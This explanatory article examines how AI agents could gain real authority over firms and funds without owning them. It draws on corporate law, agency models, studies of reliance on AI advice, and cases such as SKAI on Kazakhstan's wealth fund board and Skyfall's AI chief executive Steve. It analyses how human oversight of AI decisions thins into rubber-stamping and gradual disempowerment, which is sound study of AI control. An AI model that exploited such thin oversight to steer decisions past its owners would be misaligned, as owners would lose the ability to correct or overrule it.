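# How AI systems could come to direct companies and capital without owning them

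## What does it mean to direct a company without owning it?

Directing a company means having practical control over what it does, while owning it means holding legal title, with the right to the profits and the right to sell. In most large companies, different people do the two. A hired chief executive, for example, may own no shares and still decide which factory closes. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, code or payment accounts, could come to hold a similar position, choosing suppliers or moving invested money for people who keep the title. The opportunities for this come mostly from arrangements that companies and investment funds adopted long before they could delegate decisions to AI.

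### Who decides what in a company

The law treats a company as a person for certain purposes, which lawyers call legal personhood. A company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its shareholders therefore do not own its buildings or machines. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931) used Henry Ford as an example. Ford could say in everyday speech that he owned his factories, but legally they all belonged to a corporation, and he and his family owned its shares.

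A share usually gives its owner a vote and a claim on profits, but no right to run the company. Many of the largest American companies are registered in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the business or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, can ordinarily remove them by majority vote without giving a reason, and vote on a few fundamental matters such as mergers. The board hires and fires the executive officers, who run the business day to day and delegate narrower decisions to employees. Directors need not own shares, but they must be natural persons, the legal term for human beings.

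Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The guide adds that directors should critically examine what managers tell them and "not accept it blindly".

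Many smaller American businesses are instead limited liability companies, or LLCs. An LLC is also a legal person, but its owners, called members, set most of its internal rules in a contract called an operating agreement. Delaware requires human directors for corporations but not for LLCs.

### Who decides what in a fund

A saver who puts money in a mutual fund is one step further from the decisions. The saver owns shares in the fund, the fund owns shares in companies, and a separate firm, the fund manager or "investment adviser", chooses which companies. Fund managers usually also cast the votes attached to those shares, which is called proxy voting. ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), the yearbook of the American fund industry's trade association, reports that US funds had $45.1 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, held mostly on behalf of nearly 130 million individual investors.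 The funds owned 33 percent of all US corporate shares.

Every mutual fund has a board, but the board has little to direct except the manager. The Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* explains that a fund has no employees of its own. Its independent directors approve the manager's fee each year and watch for conflicts of interest, but they typically do not dismiss the manager. The council compares dismissal to replacing a company's entire operational staff and would reserve it for cases such as fraud. It represents these directors and makes the comparison in their defence, so it is not a neutral judge of how vigilant they are. The comparison is still useful because it describes directors who have the full right to dismiss a manager but can rarely use it without serious disruption.

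### The separation of ownership and control

The standard account of how owners lost the power to direct large companies is Berle and Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). It compares the investor in a modern corporation to a craftsman who entered a factory and gave up the direction of his work for a wage. The investor likewise gave up the direction of his property and might become no more than a "recipient of the wages of capital".

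Means had published the statistics behind the book a year earlier. He split the ordinary idea of ownership into interests (the expectation of benefit) and powers, and used the word "control" only for the powers. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interests while a guardian has the powers. He argued that control of a corporation belongs, for practical purposes, to whoever can actually select the board, even if they don't hold most of the shares.

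The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 percent of the stock at the end of 1929, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent. No director held as much as 0.1 percent. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy form giving the vote to a committee picked by the existing management. Management could therefore choose its own successors, which Means called management control. Where ownership was less scattered, legal devices could also separate control from ownership. The Van Sweringen brothers directed eight major railroads with over two billion dollars in assets on an investment of less than twenty million dollars, using a chain of holding companies that each owned a controlling stake in the next.

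Means sorted the 200 largest American corporations outside finance by who controlled them. Management controlled 44 percent of the companies and 58 percent of their wealth, while individuals or groups who owned at least half the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth. Managers had come to control most of this wealth without taking ownership from the shareholders. Means had reasonably reliable information for just under two-thirds of the firms and called some of his classifications careful guesses. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between 58 and 6 percent is too wide for that uncertainty to matter much.

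### Why the people in charge may not do what the owners want

The separation can cause harm because managers often don't do what owners would have done. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why. In economics, an agent is a person or firm, not a piece of software, that a principal engages to perform a service on its behalf and gives some power to make decisions. If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make different choices than the principal would have made.

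Toland Pumps, an invented family firm, makes irrigation pumps. Three siblings own 95 percent of it and make up its board. Their hired manager, Hale, owns the other 5 percent. Hale wants a $60,000 company car where a $30,000 one would do. The extra $30,000 reduces the firm's value, but Hale bears only $1,500 of that loss and the siblings bear the other $28,500. Jensen and Meckling make the same calculation for a founder who sells 5 percent of a firm and then bears only 95 cents of each dollar spent on office comforts. They suspected that a bigger problem than perks was that a manager with a small stake has less reason to put effort into finding new business or learning a new technology.

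The siblings can pay for an audit or set spending limits, and the expense of doing so is a monitoring cost. Hale can spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, which is a bonding cost. Some divergence between Hale's decisions and the siblings' interests will remain, because removing it entirely would cost more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling call the loss from this remaining divergence the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of the monitoring costs, the bonding costs and the residual loss.

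Part of this theory about self-interested people also applies to AI agents, even though they have no use for a company car. Suppose the siblings instruct an AI agent to raise this year's profit, and it cancels the free maintenance visits that kept farmers loyal to the brand. Nobody acted out of greed, but the siblings still have to choose between paying to check the agent's decisions and accepting the loss.

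### The right to decide and the power to decide

Checking a decision takes knowledge, and the person who delegates usually has less of it than the person they delegate to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds a mathematical model on this observation. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever signs it. If Hale proposes a new foundry to cast the pump housings, the siblings have the right to refuse. But Hale has visited the foundries and they have not, so refusing could easily leave them with a worse supplier. As long as Hale's aims are not too far from their own, it makes sense for them to sign, which gives Hale real authority over suppliers without any formal authority.

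Aghion and Tirole find that a superior defers to subordinates more often when the superior has too many matters to look into or too little time before a decision is due. This can happen at every level of a company. Shareholders may have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives may rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. A person can lose authority through a series of decisions that were each reasonable.

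AI could strengthen or weaken a board's real authority. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), written for the International Bar Association, points out that boards depend on the executives they supervise for information, and that directors could use AI to study markets and old board papers themselves. A board that did so would recover some real authority from its managers, but would keep it only if the directors could also judge what the AI gave them. Otherwise they would depend on the AI for information they could not check, as they had depended on the executives.

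### Four routes to control without title

The simplest route is for the owners to delegate decisions to an AI. The Toland siblings, for example, might run the firm themselves and have an AI agent buy steel, then also price pumps, and later decide which customers get credit. They would keep all their shares and could take back any of these tasks. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan (2026) gives an economic reason to expect such delegation. Owners employ managers because no one can write down in advance what to do about every price change or unreliable supplier. When a decision can be reduced to a computable rule, a manager's discretion is worth less, and a machine can apply the rule continuously. Fagan also notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because too much of what happens to a business is unforeseen.

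AI can also replace managers. Hale retires, and instead of hiring a successor, the siblings let an AI agent draw up the budget, instruct the staff and report to them each quarter. Little changes formally, because the board was always entitled to decide who manages. But the siblings never knew the business as Hale did, and Hale was best placed to notice the software's mistakes. Working owners who delegate tasks have done those tasks before, whereas this board supervises work that none of its members could do.

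An AI can also gain control from outside the firm. Suppose the siblings sell most of their shares to investment funds whose managers use AI to choose investments and decide how to vote. The AI now has a part in electing the board of Toland Pumps, although nobody at the company installed it and the savers whose money bought the shares may not know it exists. Means defined control as the power to select the board, so by his test this is the most direct route.

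The last possibility is a company with no human members. The siblings turn the firm into an LLC, write an operating agreement under which software makes the decisions, and then leave or die without successors. Lawyers call the result a zero-member LLC and disagree about whether the law allows it. Fagan gives the simpler example of an automated newsletter that collects articles, mails them to subscribers and takes payment. If the record of its ownership were lost, the newsletter would continue as before, except that no one would know whose it was. This shows little more than that the situation is conceivable for a very simple business, since a pump factory also has to deal with leases, employees and broken machines. Unlike the other routes, this one leaves no shareholder or member with the right to take the decisions back.

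### Tool, accepted adviser, or beyond overruling

People use the phrase "the AI runs it" for very different situations. Suppose Ruth Toland is responsible for a firm's prices, and the firm's software produces a price list every Monday.

In one version, Ruth treats the list as a forecast. She knows that a dealer in the next county is about to close and that a wet spring has hurt demand, so she changes some prices and leaves others. The AI is a tool and Ruth has control. She still has control if the tool makes her far more powerful, for instance by letting her direct ten companies instead of one. Her added power may worry her competitors or employees, but it has not passed to the software.

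In another version, Ruth approves the list each week in under a minute. She has formal authority and the AI has most of the real authority, though she could start reading the list properly next Monday. How often she agrees with the AI does not show how much real authority she has, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also agree nearly every time. Her real authority depends on whether she has the information and time to spot a bad price, and whether she would act if she spotted one. This kind of approval is already legally risky for directors, because Delaware expects them not to accept information blindly.

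In the last version, Ruth still has the legal right to overrule the software, but no one at Toland Pumps can use that right without doing the firm more harm than any wrong price would. The employees who used to set prices have left, the software adjusts thousands of prices a day in step with its own purchasing and production plans, and switching it off would halt deliveries within hours. This can happen without the AI resisting or deceiving anybody. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation. It predicts that AI work may become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee.

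The boundary between the last two versions depends on how expensive it is for owners to overrule management, a problem that predates software. In the late 1920s John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana and had been in substantial control of it for years, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. As Means recounts, Stewart refused, kept Rockefeller from using the company's machinery for collecting proxies, and won the support of the whole board. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense, and won the board election of March 1929 with 59 percent of the outstanding votes. Means left open whether an owner with the same stake but less money or prestige could have won.

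## How does authority move to an AI inside a firm?

Rockefeller knew he had lost control of Standard Oil of Indiana when Colonel Stewart refused to resign. Owners who delegate to an AI may never face a refusal that shows them they have lost control. They can start by letting the software prepare a decision and, some years later, let it choose which decisions a person sees. Each change saves time but leaves the person knowing a little less about the business.

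### From drafting options to setting the rules

Ruth Toland's brother Daniel decides which dealers may buy Toland pumps on credit. He begins by having an AI agent review each dealer's accounts and payment history and draft two or three possible credit limits, with arguments for each. Daniel knows the dealers, and he can choose any of the options or write his own. But he may stop noticing risks that the draft leaves out.

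Stadler and Reeves (2025) describe a similar case in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool sneakers with $85 million in revenue. They worked with its executives for a year from October 2023, while the family firm was deciding to outsource all its production and enter the US market. They gave ChatGPT the agenda of some meetings, asked it questions during others, and used it afterwards to answer the executives' questions. The executives found its suggestions clichéd when nobody refined the questions, but they found ChatGPT very useful when an experienced adviser operated it, mostly because its clumsy interruptions made them stop and think.

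The executives also began to rely on ChatGPT's lists to be complete. Before one announcement, it listed a wide range of points to settle but omitted the legal ones, which the executives might normally have raised themselves. The team had to find a solution afterwards. This is one firm using a 2023 model, and the verdict on what worked comes largely from interviews with the two brothers who run it. Reeves also chairs the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm with an interest in the finding that AI needs a skilled adviser beside it. But the legal omission doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what worked, and it happened while the executives kept every power to decide. *Using AI for Board Tasks 'Completely Bypasses the Chair's Strategic Thinking'* (Shein, 2025) summarises Harvard Business Review interviews that raised a related worry that boards could lose influence if their chairs let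 AI draft the agenda.

Daniel next asks for a single recommendation, say a limit of $40,000 for a dealer in Fresno. He still opens the file and can type in another number. But where he once had to form his own view, he now starts from $40,000 and looks for a reason to change it.

Because most of the AI's recommendations look right, a manager changes the procedure so that each one takes effect at five o'clock unless he objects. He can still change any of them, but he knows only what is in the files he chooses to open. If he is away from his desk for the afternoon, the recommendations take effect as if he had approved them.

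Later he reviews only exceptions, which he defines as new dealers and limits above $50,000. He knows those cases well, and for the rest he sees monthly totals, such as the share of dealers who pay late. He can move the threshold or reverse a decision, though by then the pumps may have shipped. Aghion and Tirole call the human equivalent contingent delegation, in which the subordinate needs no prior approval and the superior can stop a project afterwards at a cost. A sensible superior intervenes only when a mistake costs more than reversing it, so smaller mistakes stand even when the superior finds them.

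Finally, Daniel lets the software set the threshold. Its records show that he approved all but two of last year's exceptions, so it raises the limit to $80,000 and, below that, flags only the cases it rates as uncertain. Daniel can still change the rule, but most of the evidence that it needs changing would be in cases he no longer sees.

Amazon took several of these steps with the employees who order goods for its retail business. As TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* recounts, the company first put demand forecasts into the software these vendor managers used, to "augment their decision-making". In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel. Vendor managers were now expected to let the system do the work, and senior executives set high targets for the share of actions taken without human involvement. At first, according to the Los Angeles Times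 (2018), managers could easily override the system, for example by ordering more stock when a brand told them about a coming marketing campaign. As the algorithms proved accurate, Amazon discouraged such changes and expected managers to justify them, which made overriding the system harder but still possible.

### Why a sensible owner lets this happen

Aghion and Tirole's model can explain why an owner would accept such a loss of influence. An owner and a subordinate are looking for a good project, and at the start neither knows what any project would pay. The owner finds out with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. If the owner finds out, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because a project chosen blindly could be a disaster. His favourite is worth αB to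 her on average, where α (at most 1) measures how well their interests match. If neither finds out, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigations, the owner can therefore expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The subordinate decides when he knows the answer and the owner does not. If E is the probability that the owner knows and e is the probability that the subordinate knows, this happens with probability (1 − E) × e, which measures the subordinate's real authority.

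In this example, B is 1, α is 0.9, and Daniel studies most credit applications himself while a human clerk prepares them. An AI agent replaces the clerk and finds a good answer far more often than the clerk did. Daniel could keep reading the files as before or largely stop.

| | E | e | Subordinate's real authority | Owner's gross benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel reads files, clerk prepares them | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
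| Daniel reads files, AI prepares them | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Daniel mostly stops reading, AI prepares them | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.82 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the subordinate's real authority more than quadruples, while Daniel's formal authority stays the same. The firm is still better off, at 0.82 against 0.78. The middle row shows that the whole improvement comes from the better subordinate, and that Daniel's inattention takes away about 0.10 of it. His inattention is sensible if the hours he saves are worth more than that.

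The model also predicts that he will be tempted to search less, because a superior gains less by looking for a better answer when the subordinate more often has a good one ready. Raising E slightly adds (1 − αe) × B per unit of probability, which is 0.55 with the clerk and 0.19 with the AI agent.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found this pattern in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters given a better AI assessed applications less accurately than those given a worse one, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. In the model, a better subordinate never leaves a sensible owner worse off. The recruiters, though, had to do the checking while someone else would suffer the consequences of a bad hire, so checking less could suit them and still harm an employer.

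Several of the model's assumptions fit software poorly. It treats α as fixed and known. If the AI agent's choices were worth less than about 0.85 of Daniel's best, the firm would end up below the 0.78 it started with, and Daniel, who now knows the best answer one time in twenty, would be slow to find out. The model also assumes that a subordinate who doesn't know the answer says so and proposes nothing, but ChatGPT's list at Giesswein had a legal gap and came with no warning about it.

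Another difference favours close supervision of AI agents. In the model, human subordinates put in less effort when they expect a superior to overrule them, which gives the superior a reason to hold back. Software does not respond this way, so Daniel can check an AI agent as often as he likes without reducing its effort.

AI can also reduce the information that reaches a company's board. In the economic model of *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a chief executive who gets advice from AI needs the board's advice less and so shares less information with the board. Firms respond by making boards less independent, and the boards then monitor less. *The rise of AI board members* raised the hope that directors could use AI to depend less on executives, but in the model, giving directors their own AI undoes only part of the harm.

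### How many decisions can people check?

Suppose Toland Pumps opens an online parts store, and its AI makes 10,000 decisions a day about prices, discounts and refunds. Five employees review them, and a careful review takes six minutes. In an eight-hour day each employee can review 80 decisions, so together they review 400, or 4 percent. Reviewing everything would take 125 employees. The five could instead look at every decision, but they would have only about 14 seconds for each.

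*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. For an AI agent that plans and acts over a long task, the book calls approval of each action "impossible by construction".

The value of reviewing 4 percent of the AI's decisions depends on how the firm picks them. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and one in a hundred is wrong, which makes 100 mistakes. A random sample of 400 decisions will contain about four of those mistakes, and the other 96 will go through. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewers will see 8,000 decisions and about 80 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate quite well. The owners can therefore use random checks to learn how the AI is doing overall, but the checks give them almost no say in individual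 cases.

The firm could instead send its reviewers the 400 decisions that the software rates as least certain. The reviewers would probably catch more mistakes, but they would never see mistakes the software made with high confidence, and they could no longer work out the overall error rate. As a compromise, they could split the day between flagged and random cases, but this works only if a person, not the software, draws the random ones.

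Firms can also make each review more effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several methods, such as having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, requiring written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed to check for rubber-stamping. These methods take time, and if they lengthen a review from six minutes to nine, the five employees cover 2.7 percent of decisions instead of 4.

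### Decisions that can be computed

Checking might matter less if a machine can work out the right answer, and Fagan expects managers' discretion to lose value for the same reason. He gives the example of buying raw materials. A manager told to pay a set price gains nothing when the market falls. Telling the manager to buy at the lowest price fixes that, but could mean buying from a supplier whose materials don't last or who is in trouble with regulators. If a machine can take such problems into account, the manager has less left to decide.

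Fagan applies the same reasoning to oversight. He imagines a tax-preparation company whose algorithm scans the tax code and updates its own advice. At first the directors may want human specialists to double-check the updates. If the algorithm is better than the specialists, he expects that the directors will only need to make sure it stays better, which might take little more than confirming that the software is up to date. He notes that nobody expects an accountant to check a pocket calculator by hand. But directors who did so little might not satisfy a court, since Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that judges should defer to boards only where AI supports human judgment without replacing it.

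Relying on an AI is like relying on a calculator when somebody can check the decision afterwards, as anyone can redo a sum. It is much harder to judge whether closing a factory was right, because the results take years to arrive and nobody sees what would have happened if it had stayed open. A firm also needs some specialists who still do the work to confirm that the software still outperforms them.

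Unforeseen change, the limit Fagan concedes, would affect Daniel's credit decisions too. Suppose a drought leads the state to restrict irrigation, and dealers who have paid on time for twenty years suddenly can't. A credit rule based on those twenty years would keep approving them. An AI agent that follows the news and reasons about it might not, so unforeseen change is less of a limit for today's agents than for a fixed rule. It is still a serious problem for the people in charge, because Daniel's judgment would matter most in a drought, and after several years of seeing only exceptions he may no longer know which dealers have savings.

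### Do people follow the AI's advice?

Many executives at large companies say they trust AI to influence or make business decisions. In a December 2024 survey of 300 top executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 44 percent said they would override a decision they had already planned because of AI insights, and 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. Fifty-five percent said they worked at firms where AI-driven insights had replaced or frequently bypassed traditional decision-making. Wakefield Research conducted the survey, and the business-software company SAP paid for it and published the results in *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025).

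There are good reasons to discount these figures. According to the press release, 74 percent of the executives had more confidence in AI for advice than in their family and friends. SAP's infographic, *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), instead refers to business advice and compares AI with "colleagues and friends". Bana and Julka repeat that version. Trusting AI more than family is a much weaker claim than trusting it more than colleagues on business matters. The infographic also gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, which would require about 1,000 respondents, but the survey had 300, for which the margin is about 5.7. The release also promotes an SAP data product as a foundation for trustworthy AI. The survey was an online questionnaire, so at best it records what executives were willing to say in one.

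Experiments that record actual choices mostly find that AI advice partly influences people. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio after an AI gave them a recommendation they were free to ignore. About 28 to 40 percent of the difference between recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. If two recommendations differed by 20 percentage points in the share of stocks, the portfolios would differ by roughly 6 to 8 points. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their returns for that risk.

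People accept an algorithm more readily when they still make the final decision. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants competed on price and could adopt a pricing algorithm at the start of each series of rounds. Between 45 and 86 percent adopted it, depending on the version of the experiment and the series. Adoption was consistently higher when the algorithm only recommended a price than when it set the price itself. Adoption also declined over the experiment, particularly among participants whose algorithm set the price. This suggests that a firm will find it easier to introduce an AI as an adviser and expand its role later than to let it make decisions from the start.

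Following an AI's advice can make decisions worse. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its forecasts got worse, while the peer group became more cautious and its forecasts improved. One company's share price over one month is a weak test of accuracy, because a sharp rise would have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate, but the increase in confidence does not depend on what the price did.

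Asking an AI to explain its recommendations may not help people judge them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some also saw its reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, the reasons made evaluators rely more on the AI and did not improve their own judgment. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. The AI was GPT-4, according to an earlier account of the experiment (Lane, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage*). A newer model might give better reasons, but those would also be more persuasive when the recommendation is wrong.

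Judges have worked with algorithmic advice for longer than most managers, and they often reject it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and several other studies in which judges frequently overrode algorithms. When judges departed from the algorithm, some did better than it and others did worse, and some departures may have reflected racial bias. A company that forbids overrides would prevent some employees' errors but lose the judgment of its best people, and it may not know in advance who those people are.

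As software developers gain experience with AI agents, they give them more freedom. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for problems instead, much as Daniel moved to reviewing exceptions. Anthropic cautions that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. Programmers can also test code within minutes, while someone approving a five-year lease can't check the decision that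 quickly.

Most directors still see AI as peripheral to their work, according to research described in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*. Companies also take authority back from AI. After outages on its retail site, Amazon announced "controlled friction" for software changes to the most critical parts of the shopping system, and Fortune (2026) reports that changes made with AI now get more scrutiny.

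Amazon has been testing warehouse software that rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move as package volumes shift. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes managers overriding the software, disabling it or dodging it. Amazon responded with plans for stricter enforcement, which shows that managers who distrust an AI can ignore it only as long as their own superiors let them.

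## What authority have companies handed to AI so far?

Amazon gave its ordering software much of the vendor managers' authority but no title. Other organisations have announced an AI as a board member or chief executive, often without making clear what it decides. Judging such an appointment requires knowing which decisions the AI may make, who can overrule it and what the results have been.

### Advisers and observers

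In early 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer position for an AI system named Aiden Insight. The lawyer Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, describes software that follows live discussions, picks out the main themes and offers the directors data and proposals. It has no vote, and the directors are free to ignore it. The news agency Fergana reports that a 2025 version added a live news feed, a tool for looking up financial figures and a function that analyses all the group's holdings. Neither account mentions a decision that IHC made differently because of the system.

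An AI observer without a vote could still gain real authority. If IHC's directors knew a subsidiary only through Aiden Insight's analysis, that analysis might determine whether they sold the subsidiary. A list of Aiden Insight's features doesn't show whether the directors depend on its analysis this way.

Even less is public about the AI system at Lloyds Banking Group. According to Bana and Julka, Lloyds is the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to officially use an AI system in its board's work. The project is a pilot, and they don't describe any decisions the system is allowed to make. They also mention Alice Ing, a virtual adviser to the board of the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales, and Einstein, an AI platform that the chief executive of Salesforce said in 2018 regularly attended executive meetings. Fergana adds a humanoid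 robot that advises the board of Realbotix, a robot maker. Salesforce and Realbotix both sell this kind of technology, so using it in their own meetings also advertised their products.

### Did VITAL have a vote?

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital fund in Hong Kong, announced in May 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL analysed possible investments in biotechnology, using more than 50 measures of risk. Fergana reports that it could vote on investment decisions alongside the other board members, and Bana and Julka also say it had "actual voting rights".

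These reports could describe either of two arrangements. Hong Kong law might have recognised VITAL as a director, so that its vote counted towards the company's formal resolutions. Or the human partners might have agreed to treat the program's output as a vote, for instance by refusing to invest in anything it rejected. The second arrangement needs no change in the law, because partners can adopt whatever investment rule they like, and it fits better with a vote that covered only investments. Neither Fergana nor Bana and Julka offer evidence of legal recognition, and Bana and Julka note that most jurisdictions require directors to be human. The claim that VITAL had a legal vote is therefore unproven and probably wrong.

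A private agreement could still have given VITAL real authority. If the partners agreed never to fund a company that VITAL rejected, the algorithm had a veto for as long as they kept to the agreement, though they could have dropped it at their next meeting.

Bana and Julka repeat the claim that VITAL helped the fund avoid financial collapse, but they don't report the fund's returns. Even good returns would be hard to credit to the algorithm unless we knew which investments the partners would have made on their own.

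### The AI on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund

The AI system SKAI has a much better documented seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The state holds its national companies through the fund, whose only shareholder is the government and whose board is chaired by the prime minister. The fund announced SKAI in *First in the Region* (2025) as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". The system uses a Kazakh-language model and analyses regulations, board decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's history. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. Such votes can involve large sums, since the board's powers, as listed by Ospanov, include setting the terms of bond issues and buying or selling stakes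 of 10 percent or more in other companies.

According to the official documents, SKAI is a board member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025. The fund's securities are listed on the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE), whose *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) put the board at six directors after a departure the day before SKAI's election. One human director joined in December, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) then put the board at "eight people". The six earlier directors and the new one make seven, so the eighth member must be SKAI.

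The documents are less consistent about whether SKAI is independent. Ospanov reports that the fund notified the exchange that SKAI had been elected as an independent director. In the fund's sustainability report, however, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all of them human, and SKAI simply as a member. The label "independent" was always an odd fit, because independent directors are supposed to check a company's management, while SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own portfolio companies. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn how they phrase them.

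At its first board meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75 percent from 411 billion a year earlier, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's office in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). It also forecast that purchases would exceed the annual plan by a wide margin. This information is useful to a board, but an employee could have compiled it in a spreadsheet. The office says SKAI can generate recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but its account of the meeting mentions no vote.

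The annual report records attendance but not how anyone voted. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings between its election and the end of the year. The report attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons" and does not explain further why SKAI missed a meeting. The board votes on an issue only after the relevant committee has examined it in detail, and at the end of 2025 SKAI was not a member of the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee.

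The board decides by simple majority. When SKAI joined six human directors, its vote could change the outcome only if they split three to three, assuming everyone voted. With seven human directors, its vote could matter if four supported a proposal and three opposed it. SKAI could then vote against the proposal and create a tie, which would block it unless the chairman had a casting vote. Such splits are probably rare on a board that the government elects and the prime minister chairs. Polovinko said that SKAI has one vote and that people will make the decisions.

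The vote may also have no legal force. Under Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies*, only an individual may be a board member, and members may not transfer their functions to others. The fund defends the appointment by citing its special statute, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision determines who chooses the directors and does not change who is eligible.

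Ospanov also raises a more practical problem with absentee ballots, which the board used for 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. If an employee signs SKAI's ballot, a court might find that the employee is performing a director's functions, which the law forbids. If nobody signs, it is unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum. Ospanov advises investors who do business with the fund to seek written promises of compensation in case a court later invalidates a decision. A decision would presumably be easier to defend if the human directors had passed it by a clear majority without SKAI, so the fund has a reason never to let SKAI cast the deciding vote.

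The other directors can outvote SKAI, the government can remove it, and the people who operate it decide what it reads and how to word its questions. The IT specialists Fergana consulted dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt, although one thought a system trained on well-structured data could be useful. Judging by the published record, SKAI supplies analysis to a powerful board and may have formal authority, but it is not known to have had real authority over any decision.

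### Three small businesses run by Steve

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has given software much more to do in much smaller companies. It bought three digital businesses and runs them with Steve, a network of AI agents that it calls the world's first AI chief executive. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft had already appointed a virtual executive, Tang Yu, as a rotating chief executive, but PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) judged that this attempt fell short.

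In July 2026, according to PYMNTS, Skyfall AI's original plan was to let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans signed the acquisition documents, set up banking and filed taxes. By November the company had given people a larger role. In its press release, it reserved the goals, the permissions and all "business-critical decisions" for a human owner. In the same release, it invited founders to sell start-ups that would run "100% autonomously", a description that can be accurate only if it excludes the decisions reserved for the owner.

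Before Steve acts, a component called the policy engine compares the proposed action with an ordered list of rules. It considers the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers, and then does one of four things:

- lets the action run automatically
- lets it run and notifies the owner
- holds it until the owner approves
- blocks it

Daniel Toland used similar arrangements one after another as he handed over credit decisions. Steve's owner can use them all at once, choosing a different one for each kind of decision.

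Skyfall gives the example of an owner who lets Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and wants to approve anything larger. The limit protects the owner against one large mistake but not against many small ones. If the parts store at Toland Pumps used this rule, its AI could issue 200 refunds of $30 in a day, a total of $6,000, without anyone's approval. To prevent that, the owner would also need to limit the daily total.

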